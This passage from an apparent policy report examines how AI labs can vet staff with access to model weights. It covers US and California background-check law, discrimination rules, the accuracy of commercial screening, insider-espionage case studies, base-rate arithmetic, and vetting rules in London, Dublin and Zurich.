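| Rules with a disparate impact | Title VII, 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k) | Business necessity | Jobs under a federal security programme, § 2000e-2(g) |

The exceptions in the last column all depend on the federal government, so a lab with no classified contract can't invoke them by declaring that its weights matter to national security.

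### Criminal records and disparate impact

The last row of the table is explained by Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also covers rules that look neutral but exclude one group much more often than another, which is called disparate impact. Suppose a lab rejects everyone with a conviction, and this excludes 12 per cent of its Black applicants and 4 per cent of its white ones. The lab would have to show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, it could lose if an applicant identified an alternative that served the lab equally well with less disparity and the lab refused to adopt it. A rule limited to theft, fraud and computer intrusion would be much easier to defend than a ban on all convictions.

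The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, issued guidance in 2012 on how the law applies to criminal records. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII.

The federal retreat changes little for a lab in San Francisco, because California has its own rule, section 11017.1 of title 2 of its Code of Regulations. The rule adopted the EEOC's definition of disparate impact in 2017, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *New Fair Employment and Housing Act Regulations* (2017). A revised version took effect on October 1, 2023, according to LCW's *California Modifies Regulation for Considering Criminal History in Employment Decisions*. The California Civil Rights Department's *Additional Modifications to Text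 of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2023), a late draft of that revision, forbids any use of conviction history that has an unjustified adverse impact on a protected group.

### Does California law block counterintelligence checks?

In his Senate testimony of April 2026, Lyons said that ICRAA "in effect" prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because a candidate can obtain the finished report and a counterintelligence assessment should not go to its subject. He asked Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to run such checks. His worry is reasonable, because if the candidate does work for a foreign intelligence service, a copy of the report would show that service what the lab had noticed.

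But ICRAA covers fewer checks than Lyons implied. It regulates agencies that collect information on people, for a fee, to furnish reports to third parties (California Civil Code section 1786.2), which a lab's own security staff do not do. A separate rule, section 1786.53, covers employers who do their own research. They must give the candidate a copy of any public record they find, but "public records" here means only records of arrests, indictments, convictions, civil court actions, tax liens and outstanding judgments. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) interprets the rule in the same way.

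An analyst employed by the lab could therefore search foreign company registers, patents, conference programmes and the announcements of government talent programmes, and write a memo on the findings. ICRAA would not entitle the candidate to the memo. If the analyst found a lawsuit against her, the lab would have to give her a copy of the court record within seven days, unless she had ticked a box to waive it. If the lab rejected her because of the lawsuit, it would have to give her the copy even if she had waived it. She might still be able to see the memo, because California's general privacy law (not the law Lyons wants Congress to override) gives job applicants some rights to see the data that large companies hold on them.

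ICRAA's notice and consent rules also don't apply when an employer suspects the person being investigated of wrongdoing. A lab that noticed an employee copying files in bulk could hire outside investigators the same day without telling him.

Lyons's complaint is therefore sound in one situation, when a lab pays an outside specialist to look into the foreign ties of someone it has no particular reason to suspect. This is probably common, because few companies employ people who read Chinese corporate filings, and a start-up with 40 staff will have to pay for that skill. The notice must then describe the nature and scope of the investigation, which gives a dishonest candidate time to tidy up her public profile, and the $10,000 minimum gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise against investigating. However, under the California Civil Code's *Obligations Of Investigative Consumer Reporting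 Agencies* (2009), a person who inspects the vendor's file may not be entitled to learn who supplied the information unless she sues.

Even in that situation, overriding ICRAA would leave the FCRA in force. A lab that bought the specialist's report would still need the candidate's written consent and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The lab would mainly gain the ability to hire someone without showing her the report, for example if the report raised doubts and the lab preferred to monitor her quietly.

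The FCRA's national-security exception applies only to federal agencies. When deciding on someone's access to classified information, an agency head or a senior official delegated the power may withhold the report from that person after finding in writing that disclosure would, for example, endanger someone or compromise classified information. The agency still needs the person's consent to obtain the report, and when the investigation ends, it must give them a copy with the classified parts removed. If Congress let companies withhold such reports permanently, companies would have more freedom under the FCRA than these agencies do.

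### Why the candidate gets a copy

The California legislature's reasons for ICRAA, given in Civil Code section 1786, include fairness, respect for privacy and the rapid growth of identity theft. A screening report may describe the wrong person, and the candidate is the person most likely to notice. Such mix-ups are a particular risk when checking for foreign ties. An analyst who searches for a common Chinese name in English spelling will find many people who share it, and a directorship in Shenzhen may belong to any of them. The lab is also harmed if it rejects a good engineer because of a mix-up.

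The candidate may also have an explanation that no database holds. Lyons himself told the senators that researchers who join talent programmes often don't know that the Chinese government is behind them, because the approach looks like an ordinary conference invitation or visiting post. If he is right, joining a talent programme is weak evidence of disloyalty until somebody asks the candidate about it. He also insisted that laws should target the Chinese party-state and not Chinese people. Secret assessments would make it hard to check whether that distinction was respected, because they would fall mostly on people with family or careers abroad, and a rejected candidate could not show that the assessor had held her background itself against her.

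In its findings for the Fair Chance Act, the legislature estimated that about seven million Californians, nearly one adult in three, have an arrest or conviction record. It cited experts who had found that steady work reduces reoffending, and that employees with records leave their jobs less often and are promoted more often than others. Those findings describe the workforce in general and are weak evidence about the risk of giving one person control of a file that nobody can recall once it is copied. The act lets the lab weigh the nature of the job, but only against the history it is allowed to see. A ten-year-old conviction for selling an employer's secrets would be highly relevant to a weight-access job, and San Francisco's rule would keep the lab from considering it. That restriction seems to harm security more than ICRAA's requirement to provide a copy of the report, which has been the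 subject of the preemption debate.

### The narrower proposals

In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel accept part of Lyons's argument but want a narrower remedy. They suggest that Congress could preempt the procedural requirements of ICRAA and similar state laws only for defined, sensitive AI roles. They would also match the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could do, with the most rigorous scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. This is easier to defend than a general exemption for technology companies, although much would depend on who defined the roles. If a lab could call any job sensitive, the proposal would amount to Lyons's. Because the preemption would apply only to state law, it would also leave the FCRA's copy rule in place.

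Their other suggestion would need no preemption. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the White House issued in June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help. Under this arrangement, the agency would keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. ICRAA would probably not apply, because the government would not be selling reports. The check might also be better, because the agencies have sources that no vendor can match.

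A candidate could find this worse than a bad vendor report, because she would learn only that the lab had withdrawn its offer, and the lab itself might not know why. Congress or the agencies could make this fairer by adopting the FCRA's rule for federal investigations. She would then get a redacted copy once the inquiry was over and a chance to point out errors, such as being mistaken for the director in Shenzhen.

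## How accurate are commercial background checks, and what can they not detect?

A candidate who sees her background report will probably object if it lists a stranger's conviction, but she has no reason to object if it omits one of her own. Screening vendors therefore learn about many of their false matches but few of their missed records. A lab hiring someone to administer its model weights needs to know about both.

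### How a vendor builds a report

The employer or the candidate sends the vendor identifying details such as a name, date of birth and Social Security number. The vendor looks for matching records in its own databases, databases it rents from other companies, and individual courthouses, according to *Market Snapshot* (2019), an industry review by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A report can take minutes or a week and cost under $10 or more than $100. Some vendors charge extra to search court files by hand, so a cheap report is more likely to rely only on databases.

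Vendors often fill their databases by buying records in bulk through intermediaries or copying them from websites, and may send employers reports that a person has barely reviewed, according to *How errors by criminal background check companies continue to harm consumers*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. If a court dismisses or seals a case after the vendor's last update, the database still shows the old charge. It also omits any convictions since that update.

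The copies also have gaps. The United States has more than 13,000 state courts of record, and some of them release criminal files only one at a time. The private "national" databases typically leave out the federal courts, which keep their records in a separate system, PACER. The vendors' trade association complains that it cannot search PACER by date of birth. The missing federal records matter for AI labs because a federal court convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's trade secrets, and a future employer who ordered only a national database search on him would probably not find the conviction.

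The vendor must then decide whether a record belongs to the candidate. Suppose she shares her name with 1,000 other adults, whose dates of birth are spread evenly over 50 years. That range contains about 18,000 dates, so the chance that at least one of the 1,000 shares hers is roughly 5 per cent. A vendor that matches on name and full date of birth will therefore rarely confuse her with someone else, but one that matches on name alone may give her the record of any of the 1,000.

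But the strict rule misses her own record if a clerk swapped two digits of her birth date, or if the court has removed birth dates from its public files to protect privacy, as some courts do. A looser rule catches such records but also returns more records that belong to other people. Fingerprints would avoid most of this trade-off, but private vendors generally search by name.

Courthouse searches give more current information, but only about the counties the vendor searches. When a vendor calls a former employer, the personnel department may confirm only job titles and dates, so a dismissal for copying files can look like an ordinary departure. The department can confirm that someone with the candidate's name held the job, but it can't tell over the telephone whether the candidate is that person.

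### How often the reports are wrong

The most direct measurement is *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024), a paper in *Criminology* by Sarah Lageson of Rutgers University and Robert Stewart of the University of Maryland. It compares the official state records of 101 people in New Jersey, which the state links to each person by fingerprint, with two private reports on the same people. One report came from a vendor that the FCRA regulates and the other from an unregulated "people search" source.

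In the regulated reports, 60 per cent of participants had at least one false positive, such as a charge that was not theirs, and 90 per cent had at least one false negative, meaning that the report left out something on their official record. The unregulated reports had similar rates, at 50 and 92 per cent. Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out* describes a participant with two decades-old drug convictions whose reports merged his record with that of another man who had used a similar alias. The other man had a long record that included attempted murder.

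These figures are alarming, but at least nine in ten participants must have had a record, since a report can't omit a charge that doesn't exist. Most applicants for engineering jobs at AI labs probably have no record, and the study can't show how often vendors wrongly attach one to them. The figures therefore do not mean that 60 per cent of all background reports contain false charges. The percentages also count everyone with at least one error, so someone with twenty charges had twenty chances to be counted, and would be counted even if the report omitted only one. Some omissions may be lawful, because the state's record lists every arrest, while the FCRA's seven-year limit keeps most old arrests out of private reports.

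The official records have faults too. In a 2016 survey cited by the CFPB, state databases contained a final outcome for only 68 per cent of arrests on average. Some of the other cases were presumably still open, but in others the court's decision had not reached the database. Someone a court has cleared can therefore appear to be awaiting trial. Stewart suggests that fingerprint checks through the state or the FBI may be better. These would prevent most mix-ups between people, but they wouldn't supply the missing outcomes.

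NCLC's *Broken Records* (2012) covers such errors as mismatched people, sealed cases, missing outcomes and misclassified offences. Its section "Sub-sub-sub Contracting" is about vendors that pass searches down a chain of other companies. The sequel, *Broken Records Redux* (2019), describes the lawsuits and settlements that followed and finds many of the same errors. The reports are good evidence that these errors happen and persist, but they don't measure how often they occur. They also draw on the experience of people harmed by background checks, so they reveal little about records that checks miss.

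Regulators' cases show how loose a vendor's matching rules can be. In October 2015 the CFPB brought a $13 million action against General Information Services and its affiliate e-Backgroundchecks.com, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Moves Against Background Screening Report Providers* (2015). It found that General Information Services did not require employers to supply a candidate's middle name, and that neither company had a written policy for checking people with common names. In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission accused RealPage, which screens tenants, of accepting a match if the surname was identical and the first name, middle name or birth date was similar.

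Plaintiffs in private lawsuits have made similar claims. HR Dive reports that in 2023 a job seeker sued the screening arm of the payroll company ADP for telling an employer that he was a convicted murderer. According to the lawsuit, public records would have shown that he and the murderer were different men.

Regulators choose whom to investigate, and the industry had nearly 2,000 vendors in 2019, so these cases can't give an error rate for the whole market. The two largest firms, First Advantage and Sterling, together took 14 per cent of the industry's revenue. A reviewer can therefore tell little about the quality of a lab's background reports without knowing which vendor the lab used and which searches it ordered.

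### The duty of "maximum possible accuracy"

Section 607(b) of the FCRA requires vendors to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". Compliance therefore depends on the vendor's procedures and not only on the result. A vendor that confuses two people may still have complied if it checked carefully, but its position is much weaker if it matched records by surname.

In January 2024 the CFPB tried to make the duty more specific in an advisory opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening*. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the opinion required vendors to have procedures that keep duplicate and expunged records out of reports and include the outcome of any criminal charge. A 2021 opinion had already warned vendors against matching people by name alone.

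The CFPB withdrew the 2024 opinion on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It also withdrew the 2021 opinion, according to Hudson Cook's *Regulatory Reversal*. NT Lakis says the CFPB left open reinstating some of the documents after a review, but told people not to rely on them in the meantime and said it would not enforce them.

The statute has not changed, and candidates can still sue vendors under it, but vendors no longer have an official list of the minimum they must do. A lab could write the same requirements into its contract with a vendor, and a reviewer could ask for evidence that it had.

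Even full compliance with these requirements would help candidates more than it would help a lab's security, because the requirements deal mainly with false or outdated entries. California's rule on verifying court records has the same limit, since it can't uncover a conviction the vendor missed.

### A clean report on the wrong person

In July 2024 the cybersecurity training company KnowBe4 announced that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. The job was on its internal AI team, according to TechTarget. KnowBe4 had interviewed him four times by video, checked that he resembled the photograph on his application, verified his references and bought a background check, and had found no problems.

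A fake IT worker from North Korea applied to a U.S. cybersecurity firm using the stolen identity of a real person in the United States. The background check came back clear because that person's record was clear, according to The Korea Daily's *U.S. cybersecurity firm detects a fake IT worker from North Korea*. His photograph was a stock picture altered with AI.

KnowBe4 caught him because he began loading malware as soon as he received his company laptop, and the laptop's monitoring software raised an alert, according to Security Boulevard's *KnowBe4 Unknowingly Hired Fake North Korean IT Worker* (2024). The security team called to offer help, and his answers made them more suspicious. KnowBe4 (2024) says that none of its systems was breached. This is the company's own account, though it shared its data with the FBI and the security firm Mandiant, whose investigation confirmed that he was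 a fake worker from North Korea.

A more accurate background check would not have stopped him, because he gave someone else's name and even perfect matching would have returned that person's record. Fingerprints alone might not have helped either, since a search would probably have found no American criminal record. The missing step was confirming that the man on the screen was the person in the records. An employer can do this much better by meeting a new hire in person, comparing his face with a government document, and checking that the document is genuine.

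The KnowBe4 case is part of a wider pattern. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reports that North Koreans seek remote jobs at US companies to earn money for the regime and collect company secrets, and that many use AI tools to disguise their voices or faces on calls. US agencies warned employers about the practice in 2022. The detected cases don't show how many such workers remain in their jobs. KnowBe4's impostor revealed himself almost at once, but one who did his work competently and copied a few documents a month would have been much harder to notice.

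### Would an accurate check find a spy?

Research on past offenders suggests that a lab would still miss most of the people it wants to screen out even if it knew exactly who each candidate was and had a complete and correct criminal record for each.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner et al., 2019) examined 83 people who had taken material from the US Department of Defense without authorisation. All were arrested after November 1985 and had been convicted or had pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. Only nine had sought a particular job in order to steal. The researchers found no evidence of such a plan among the other 74 and concluded that the overwhelming majority became malicious after joining. They used only public sources, so they may have missed intentions that some of the 74 had hidden. But most of these people probably had no plan to steal that a background check at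 hiring could have found.

Criminal records would not have singled out the 83 either. Before their arrests, 25 of them, or 30 per cent, had behaved in ways that government adjudicators would class as criminal conduct. The CFPB estimates that 70 to 100 million Americans have criminal records, which is roughly three in ten adults or somewhat more. The comparison is crude because the 25 may include people who were never convicted and people whose conduct began after they were hired. Still, it gives no sign that thieves of defence secrets are more likely than other people to have criminal records.

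Credit reports look only slightly more promising. Money was the most common motive, noted for 40 of the offenders. But the researchers found little sign of debt or other financial pressure and attributed the motive to greed, which may not show up in a credit report.

These figures can't show that vetting is useless, because the government had already vetted most of the offenders. Of the 70 whose clearance status was known, 53 held a security clearance when they began, so they had passed far more thorough checks than a commercial vendor would run. The applicants whom the government rejected could not steal defence secrets and do not appear in the study. Criminal records may be unremarkable among the 83 because earlier screening had removed the worst cases. The study does show that people who pass vetting and later steal tend to look ordinary when they are hired.

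The few who do join with a plan may look ordinary too. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes Marta Rita Velazquez, whom Cuban intelligence recruited in 1983 while she was a graduate student. She recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, and in 1985 the two travelled to Cuba on false passports for training, which included practice lie-detector tests. Velazquez later worked for several US government agencies. Montes, who passed information to Cuba for 17 years, became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency. A check of their education and criminal convictions at the start of their careers would have given an employer no reason to worry.

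More often, the problem arises years after the hiring decision. Of the 67 offenders in Herbig's study who began after 1989, about half were 40 or older when they started. One of them, Benjamin Bishop, was a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii with a top-secret clearance when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference. They became lovers and he gave her classified information. He had to report his foreign contacts, so he changed her name on the form to a masculine version. Monitoring that relies on self-reporting can miss this kind of deception.

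A spy may also have no access of their own. Herbig found that 62 of 209 offenders held no clearance when they began, and that 21 of those 62 worked through an accomplice who had access to classified information. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, typed up notes for Cuban intelligence that her husband brought home from the State Department. If a lab screened every engineer with access to its weights, the checks would not cover their spouses.

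Both studies come from the same Defense Department research centre and many of their cases overlap, so they are not independent evidence. They also include only offenders whom the authorities identified. Herbig's subjects were all American citizens, whereas many AI researchers are not. Because her data cover only 209 people over nearly seven decades, she limited herself to simple counts. But the finding that most insiders turn after they are hired also fits the Ding case.

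Colleagues sometimes noticed warning signs that records could not show. In 32 of the 83 cases that Jaros et al. studied, someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. Twenty-one offenders had told a friend, colleague or relative what they were doing, and 20 had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion, that contributed to their decision to offend.

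### Forty false alarms for every spy

Another difficulty, even for a check that works well, is that offenders are rare. Nobody knows how many malicious insiders a typical lab has, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab employs 4,000 people, two of whom intend to steal its model weights, and screens them all with a check that flags half of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

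On average, the check will catch one of the two insiders and clear the other. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 3,998 innocent employees, or about 40 people, so any given person among the 41 flagged is almost certainly innocent.

A "false alarm" here means that the check flagged someone who has no intention of stealing anything. The report may still be accurate, showing, for example, a real conviction from the person's youth or a directorship they forgot to declare. Better record matching would remove false alarms caused by other people's records, but not these.

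A general rule gives the same result. The odds that a flagged person is an insider equal the odds before the check, multiplied by the share of insiders it flags and divided by the share of innocent people it flags. Here that is 2/3,998 × 0.5/0.01, or about 1 to 40. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Insiders caught, on average | False alarms | False alarms per insider caught |
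|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 staff, 2 insiders, half caught, 1 per cent false alarms | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| The check catches every insider | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 per cent | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The lab checks only 200 weight-access staff, and both insiders are among them | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The lab checks only 200 weight-access staff, who are no likelier than others to be insiders | 0.05 | 2 | 40 |

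Doubling the share of insiders caught helps less than cutting false alarms. Checking a smaller group always reduces the number of innocent people flagged, from 40 to 2 in this example, and that alone makes careful follow-up practical. But it raises the chance that a flagged person is an insider only if insiders are concentrated in that group. They may well be, since a spy who wants the model weights has reason to seek a job near them.

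The starting assumptions probably overstate the check's accuracy. Given what Jaros and colleagues found, a criminal records search is unlikely to flag half of all insiders. If it flagged 30 per cent of insiders and 30 per cent of everyone else, a flagged person would be no more likely to be an insider than anyone else.

Because most alarms are false, it makes sense to investigate an alarm before refusing anyone a job. Suppose the lab puts its 41 flagged names through a second check that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. On average, the second check would flag 0.4 innocent people and 0.5 insiders, so a person flagged twice would be slightly more likely than not to be an insider. The drawback is that each insider would have a three in four chance of passing at least one of the checks.

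It is also hard to find a second check whose errors are independent of the first's. If one vendor attached a stranger's conviction to an engineer, another vendor that bought the same bulk data may make the same mistake. The lab would learn more from the original court file or from the engineer.

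## How far can an employer vet people who come from, or work in, other countries?

The commercial checks described so far search American records. Many people who build frontier models grew up, studied and first worked in other countries, and some now work in European offices, where different rules apply.

### How large the international workforce is

No lab publishes how many of its staff hold foreign passports or grew up abroad. The commonly quoted figure that 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET used papers from 2010 to 2021 to list the 100 most-published US researchers, the 100 most-cited and the 100 with the highest h-index (a score that combines output and citations). The three lists included 217 different people, 50 of them from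 China and 14 from India. But about 74 per cent had held university posts, and most were late in their careers or retired, so they do not represent lab staff well.

The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, classifies researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by the country of their first degree. Of the 2019 researchers who worked at US institutions, 31 per cent had taken that degree in the United States and 27 per cent in China (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). By the 2022 edition, the two groups together made up 75 per cent of top researchers at US institutions, up from 58 per cent (MacroPolo, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*). Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the Chinese share at 38 per cent.

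Where someone took their first degree is only a rough guide to their origin. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China but took his first degree at Berkeley, so this method would count him as American. None of these figures include citizenship either, and a researcher with a degree from Beijing may have been a US citizen for twenty years.

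Company announcements and visa filings give some figures on AI lab staff from other countries. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. In the second quarter of fiscal 2026, OpenAI had 63 certified applications for H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign workers, and Anthropic had 59, up from 20 and 10 a year earlier, according to Business Today (2026). The rise came despite a $100,000 fee, which a federal judge struck down in June, as Fortune (2026) reported. These filings leave out permanent residents and people on other visas, so they give little indication of how many staff come from other countries.

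### Records and references abroad

If a 30-year-old researcher moved to California from abroad at 26, a vendor that searches seven years of county records will cover her four years there but miss the three years before she moved. If the report doesn't mark those three years as unsearched, the lab may think she has a clean seven-year history.

A lab can ask a foreign applicant for a police certificate from her home country. Some countries cannot supply one, because war has destroyed the files or because nobody keeps a central register. Others may insist that she apply in person. Even a genuine certificate can mislead. A conviction may be for joining a protest, and a clean certificate comes from the same government that would be directing her if she were a spy. The certificate is therefore useful evidence about theft or fraud but nearly worthless for detecting espionage.

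References have similar problems. A former employer may have closed, may refuse to talk to a foreign company, or may be state-owned. Researchers are easier to check than most people because they publish and some of their co-authors also move abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions six years later. Someone who knew the candidate in Beijing may now work in Seattle and be able to speak freely.

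An enquiry can also do harm. If a lab tells a state-owned company in an authoritarian country that a former employee is about to administer model weights, that country's security service may learn whom to approach. If her parents still live there, the service can also put pressure on her through them. A careful employer would collect documents through the candidate, leave the job title out of any letter, and agree with her beforehand whom it may contact. Searches of public sources do not alert anyone. At a 2025 Senate hearing on research security, Anna Puglisi, a former US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, proposed a national centre for open-source information that would give institutions the results of such searches.

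### What US law says about citizenship and origin

Two federal laws limit what an employer may do with the answers, and they protect different people. Section 1324b of title 8, the U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, forbids employers with four or more staff to discriminate by citizenship status when hiring, recruiting or firing. That ban protects only citizens and nationals, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, which leaves out an engineer on an H-1B visa. Title VII bans national-origin discrimination against anyone, regardless of citizenship. It applies to employers with 15 or more staff, and section 1324b covers national origin at smaller ones, according to the Justice Department's *Types Of Discrimination*.

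| Candidate | Does § 1324b protect them from citizenship bias? | Does Title VII protect them from national-origin bias? | Status under export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | Yes | US person |
| Permanent resident | Yes, but not if they delay applying for citizenship | Yes | US person |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Yes | Yes | US person |
| H-1B visa holder | No | Yes | Foreign person |

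A lab can refuse all visa holders without violating section 1324b, but if it refuses those from China and accepts those from Canada, it would struggle to persuade a court that it was not choosing by national origin. Visa holders may also have a claim under 42 U.S.C. § 1981, a civil-rights statute on the equal right to make contracts. Courts have applied it to discrimination against noncitizens.

Section 1324b lets an employer prefer a citizen to an equally qualified noncitizen, but a lab could seldom prove that two researchers are equally qualified. Preferring foreign candidates also carries risk. In November 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published guidance on bias against American workers (McCants-Goldman, 2025, *EEOC Publishes Guidance on Discrimination Against American Nationals in Employment*).

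The EEOC explained in a letter to one employer that Title VII's national-security clause, section 703(g), covers citizenship requirements that a federal statute or executive order imposes in the interest of national security. Section 1324b permits citizenship rules that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. A company's own security policy is not enough under either law.

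The last column of the table matters because employers have confused the two sets of rules. Export rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as US persons. With few exceptions, then, they restrict access only for people whom section 1324b does not protect from citizenship bias, so an employer that reads both laws correctly will rarely find them in conflict.

The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) advises employers not to limit job advertisements to citizens because of export rules. It advises them to ask about export status only where the job involves controlled items, and to explain why they are asking. It also advises them to keep this check separate from Form I-9, which every US employer uses to confirm that a new hire may work, because workers may choose which documents to show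 for that form.

General Motors combined the two checks. Until at least September 2021, it also required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, though their residence status already settled the export question. According to the Justice Department, GM agreed in the settlement to pay $365,000, train its staff, separate the checks and accept monitoring. A lab that asks every hire for a passport as part of its vetting should therefore accept other proof of identity and store the copies separately from its I-9 files.

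The case against SpaceX was larger but ended without a ruling on the allegations. In 2023 the Justice Department alleged that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and discriminated against them at several stages of hiring. SpaceX won an injunction by arguing that the system of administrative law judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025). In February 2025, under the new administration, the department asked the judge to dismiss its complaint with prejudice, so it cannot bring the case again. The judge agreed, and a federal court then dismissed SpaceX's suit as moot, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

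No court ruled on whether SpaceX had discriminated, and the statute has not changed. A rejected applicant can still file a charge and, if the government does not act within 120 days, may be able to take a claim of intentional discrimination to an administrative law judge, but these are the same judges SpaceX challenged. The statutory penalties are also small, at $250 to $2,000 per person for a first order, before later adjustments for inflation.

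### Offices in London, Dublin and Zurich

Under Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a private employer may process data about criminal convictions only where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The employer's interest in security is not enough. Britain kept Article 10 after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 lists the permitted grounds, which include preventing or detecting unlawful acts. Swiss law classes data on criminal proceedings and penalties as sensitive, and Article 328b of the Code of Obligations lets an employer handle data about staff only if the data bear on their suitability for the job or are needed to carry out the employment contract. A conviction for computer intrusion would pass that test for a server administrator, but one for drunk driving probably would not.

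US law requires signed consent for a background report the employer buys, and lets the employer turn away a candidate who won't sign. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if the person can refuse without suffering for it and can withdraw it later. An applicant who refuses will expect to lose the job, and if an employee withdraws consent, the lab has to stop using the data. European regulators therefore regard consent at work as a weak legal basis, and a lab needs another one even when the candidate is happy to cooperate.

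A London employer can check identity and the right to work, ask for references and an explanation of gaps in a candidate's history, and request a basic criminal-record certificate. This certificate shows only "unspent" convictions, those not yet old enough for the law to disregard. In England and Wales a fine becomes spent after one year. If English courts had imposed the two fines on the engineer in the earlier San Francisco example, a London lab hiring her in late 2026 would see neither, even though the more recent one was for computer misuse. Fuller certificates exist for listed occupations such as healthcare and law, but the list does not include people who look after AI models.

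Many British employers model their vetting on the government's Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which the government applies to civil servants and many contractors. It covers identity, nationality and immigration status, three years of employment history, and unspent convictions. People must also account for time abroad that adds up to six months or more in those three years. The standard is not a security clearance, and it does not cover outside income or ties to a foreign state. A London lab that did no more than meet it would have checked less than a thorough San Francisco employer could.

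In Dublin a lab can learn even less from official records. The Irish police vet people for work with children and vulnerable adults, so other employers depend largely on what candidates declare. In Zurich candidates can order an extract of their own criminal record and give it to the employer. If a developer reports that it has screened all staff in every office, the checks may therefore have been quite different from one office to another.

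British and Irish law also go further than American law in prohibiting discrimination by nationality. Britain's Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race, so a London lab that refused all Chinese citizens would be discriminating directly. The Act makes an exception for proportionate measures to safeguard national security, but the lab would have to show that its rule qualified.

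### Is nationality a fair measure of risk?

The case for vetting people by nationality is that their governments can coerce them. At the 2025 hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, held by the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, former Energy Department under secretary Paul Dabbar said that Chinese law requires all citizens to hand over information when the state tells them to. Puglisi agreed that China could put immense pressure on its nationals in US government laboratories. Dabbar wanted those laboratories to bar nationals of adversary countries unless they had a waiver. The Senate Intelligence Committee had approved such a rule 17 to 0, but it did not become law. In 2026 US officials also floated barring foreign employees at AI labs from frontier models, until the industry objected, according to a report in The Information that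 Just Security cites.

This argument applies even to loyal staff. An honest researcher with a faultless record could come under pressure next year, and no check of her past would predict it, which is a weakness of conduct-based vetting. But a government needs some hold over a person in California before its law can compel them, usually through relatives, property or plans to return. A naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai may be more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to San Jose. Linwei Ding was already a permanent resident, and so a US person under export rules, when he began copying Google's files.

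Screening by nationality also flags far too many people. Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,000 staff in the earlier invented lab come from countries of concern, and that both malicious insiders are among them. A rule that flagged all 1,000 would catch both, but it would also flag 499 innocent people for each, compared with 40 for the records check in that example. The rule would also miss US citizens, as all the offenders in Herbig's espionage study were. Foreign services recruit Americans too. Geraldine Richmond, an American chemist and former Energy Department under secretary, told the senators that she had received a letter offering $40,000 for an hour's work.

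Suspicion also does harm. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government, and many of the prosecutions that had alarmed them later collapsed. Metz and Tan report that the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly labelled China a security threat. They also call fears of theft by Chinese nationals "not unfounded", but their example, a hacker who broke into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023, is not evidence about employees.

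### Reviewing contacts and conduct

Puglisi, who stressed the danger of coercion, also told the senators that the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity must be protected, and that closing the doors would only benefit China. The US arms-export rules already take a middle course. Just Security explains that under section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, nationality alone does not bar access to defence articles. For certain transfers, the section lets an organisation screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries: regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. Just Security proposes a similar review for lab staff who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests, while most other employees would need only a check of their status and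 of government watch lists.

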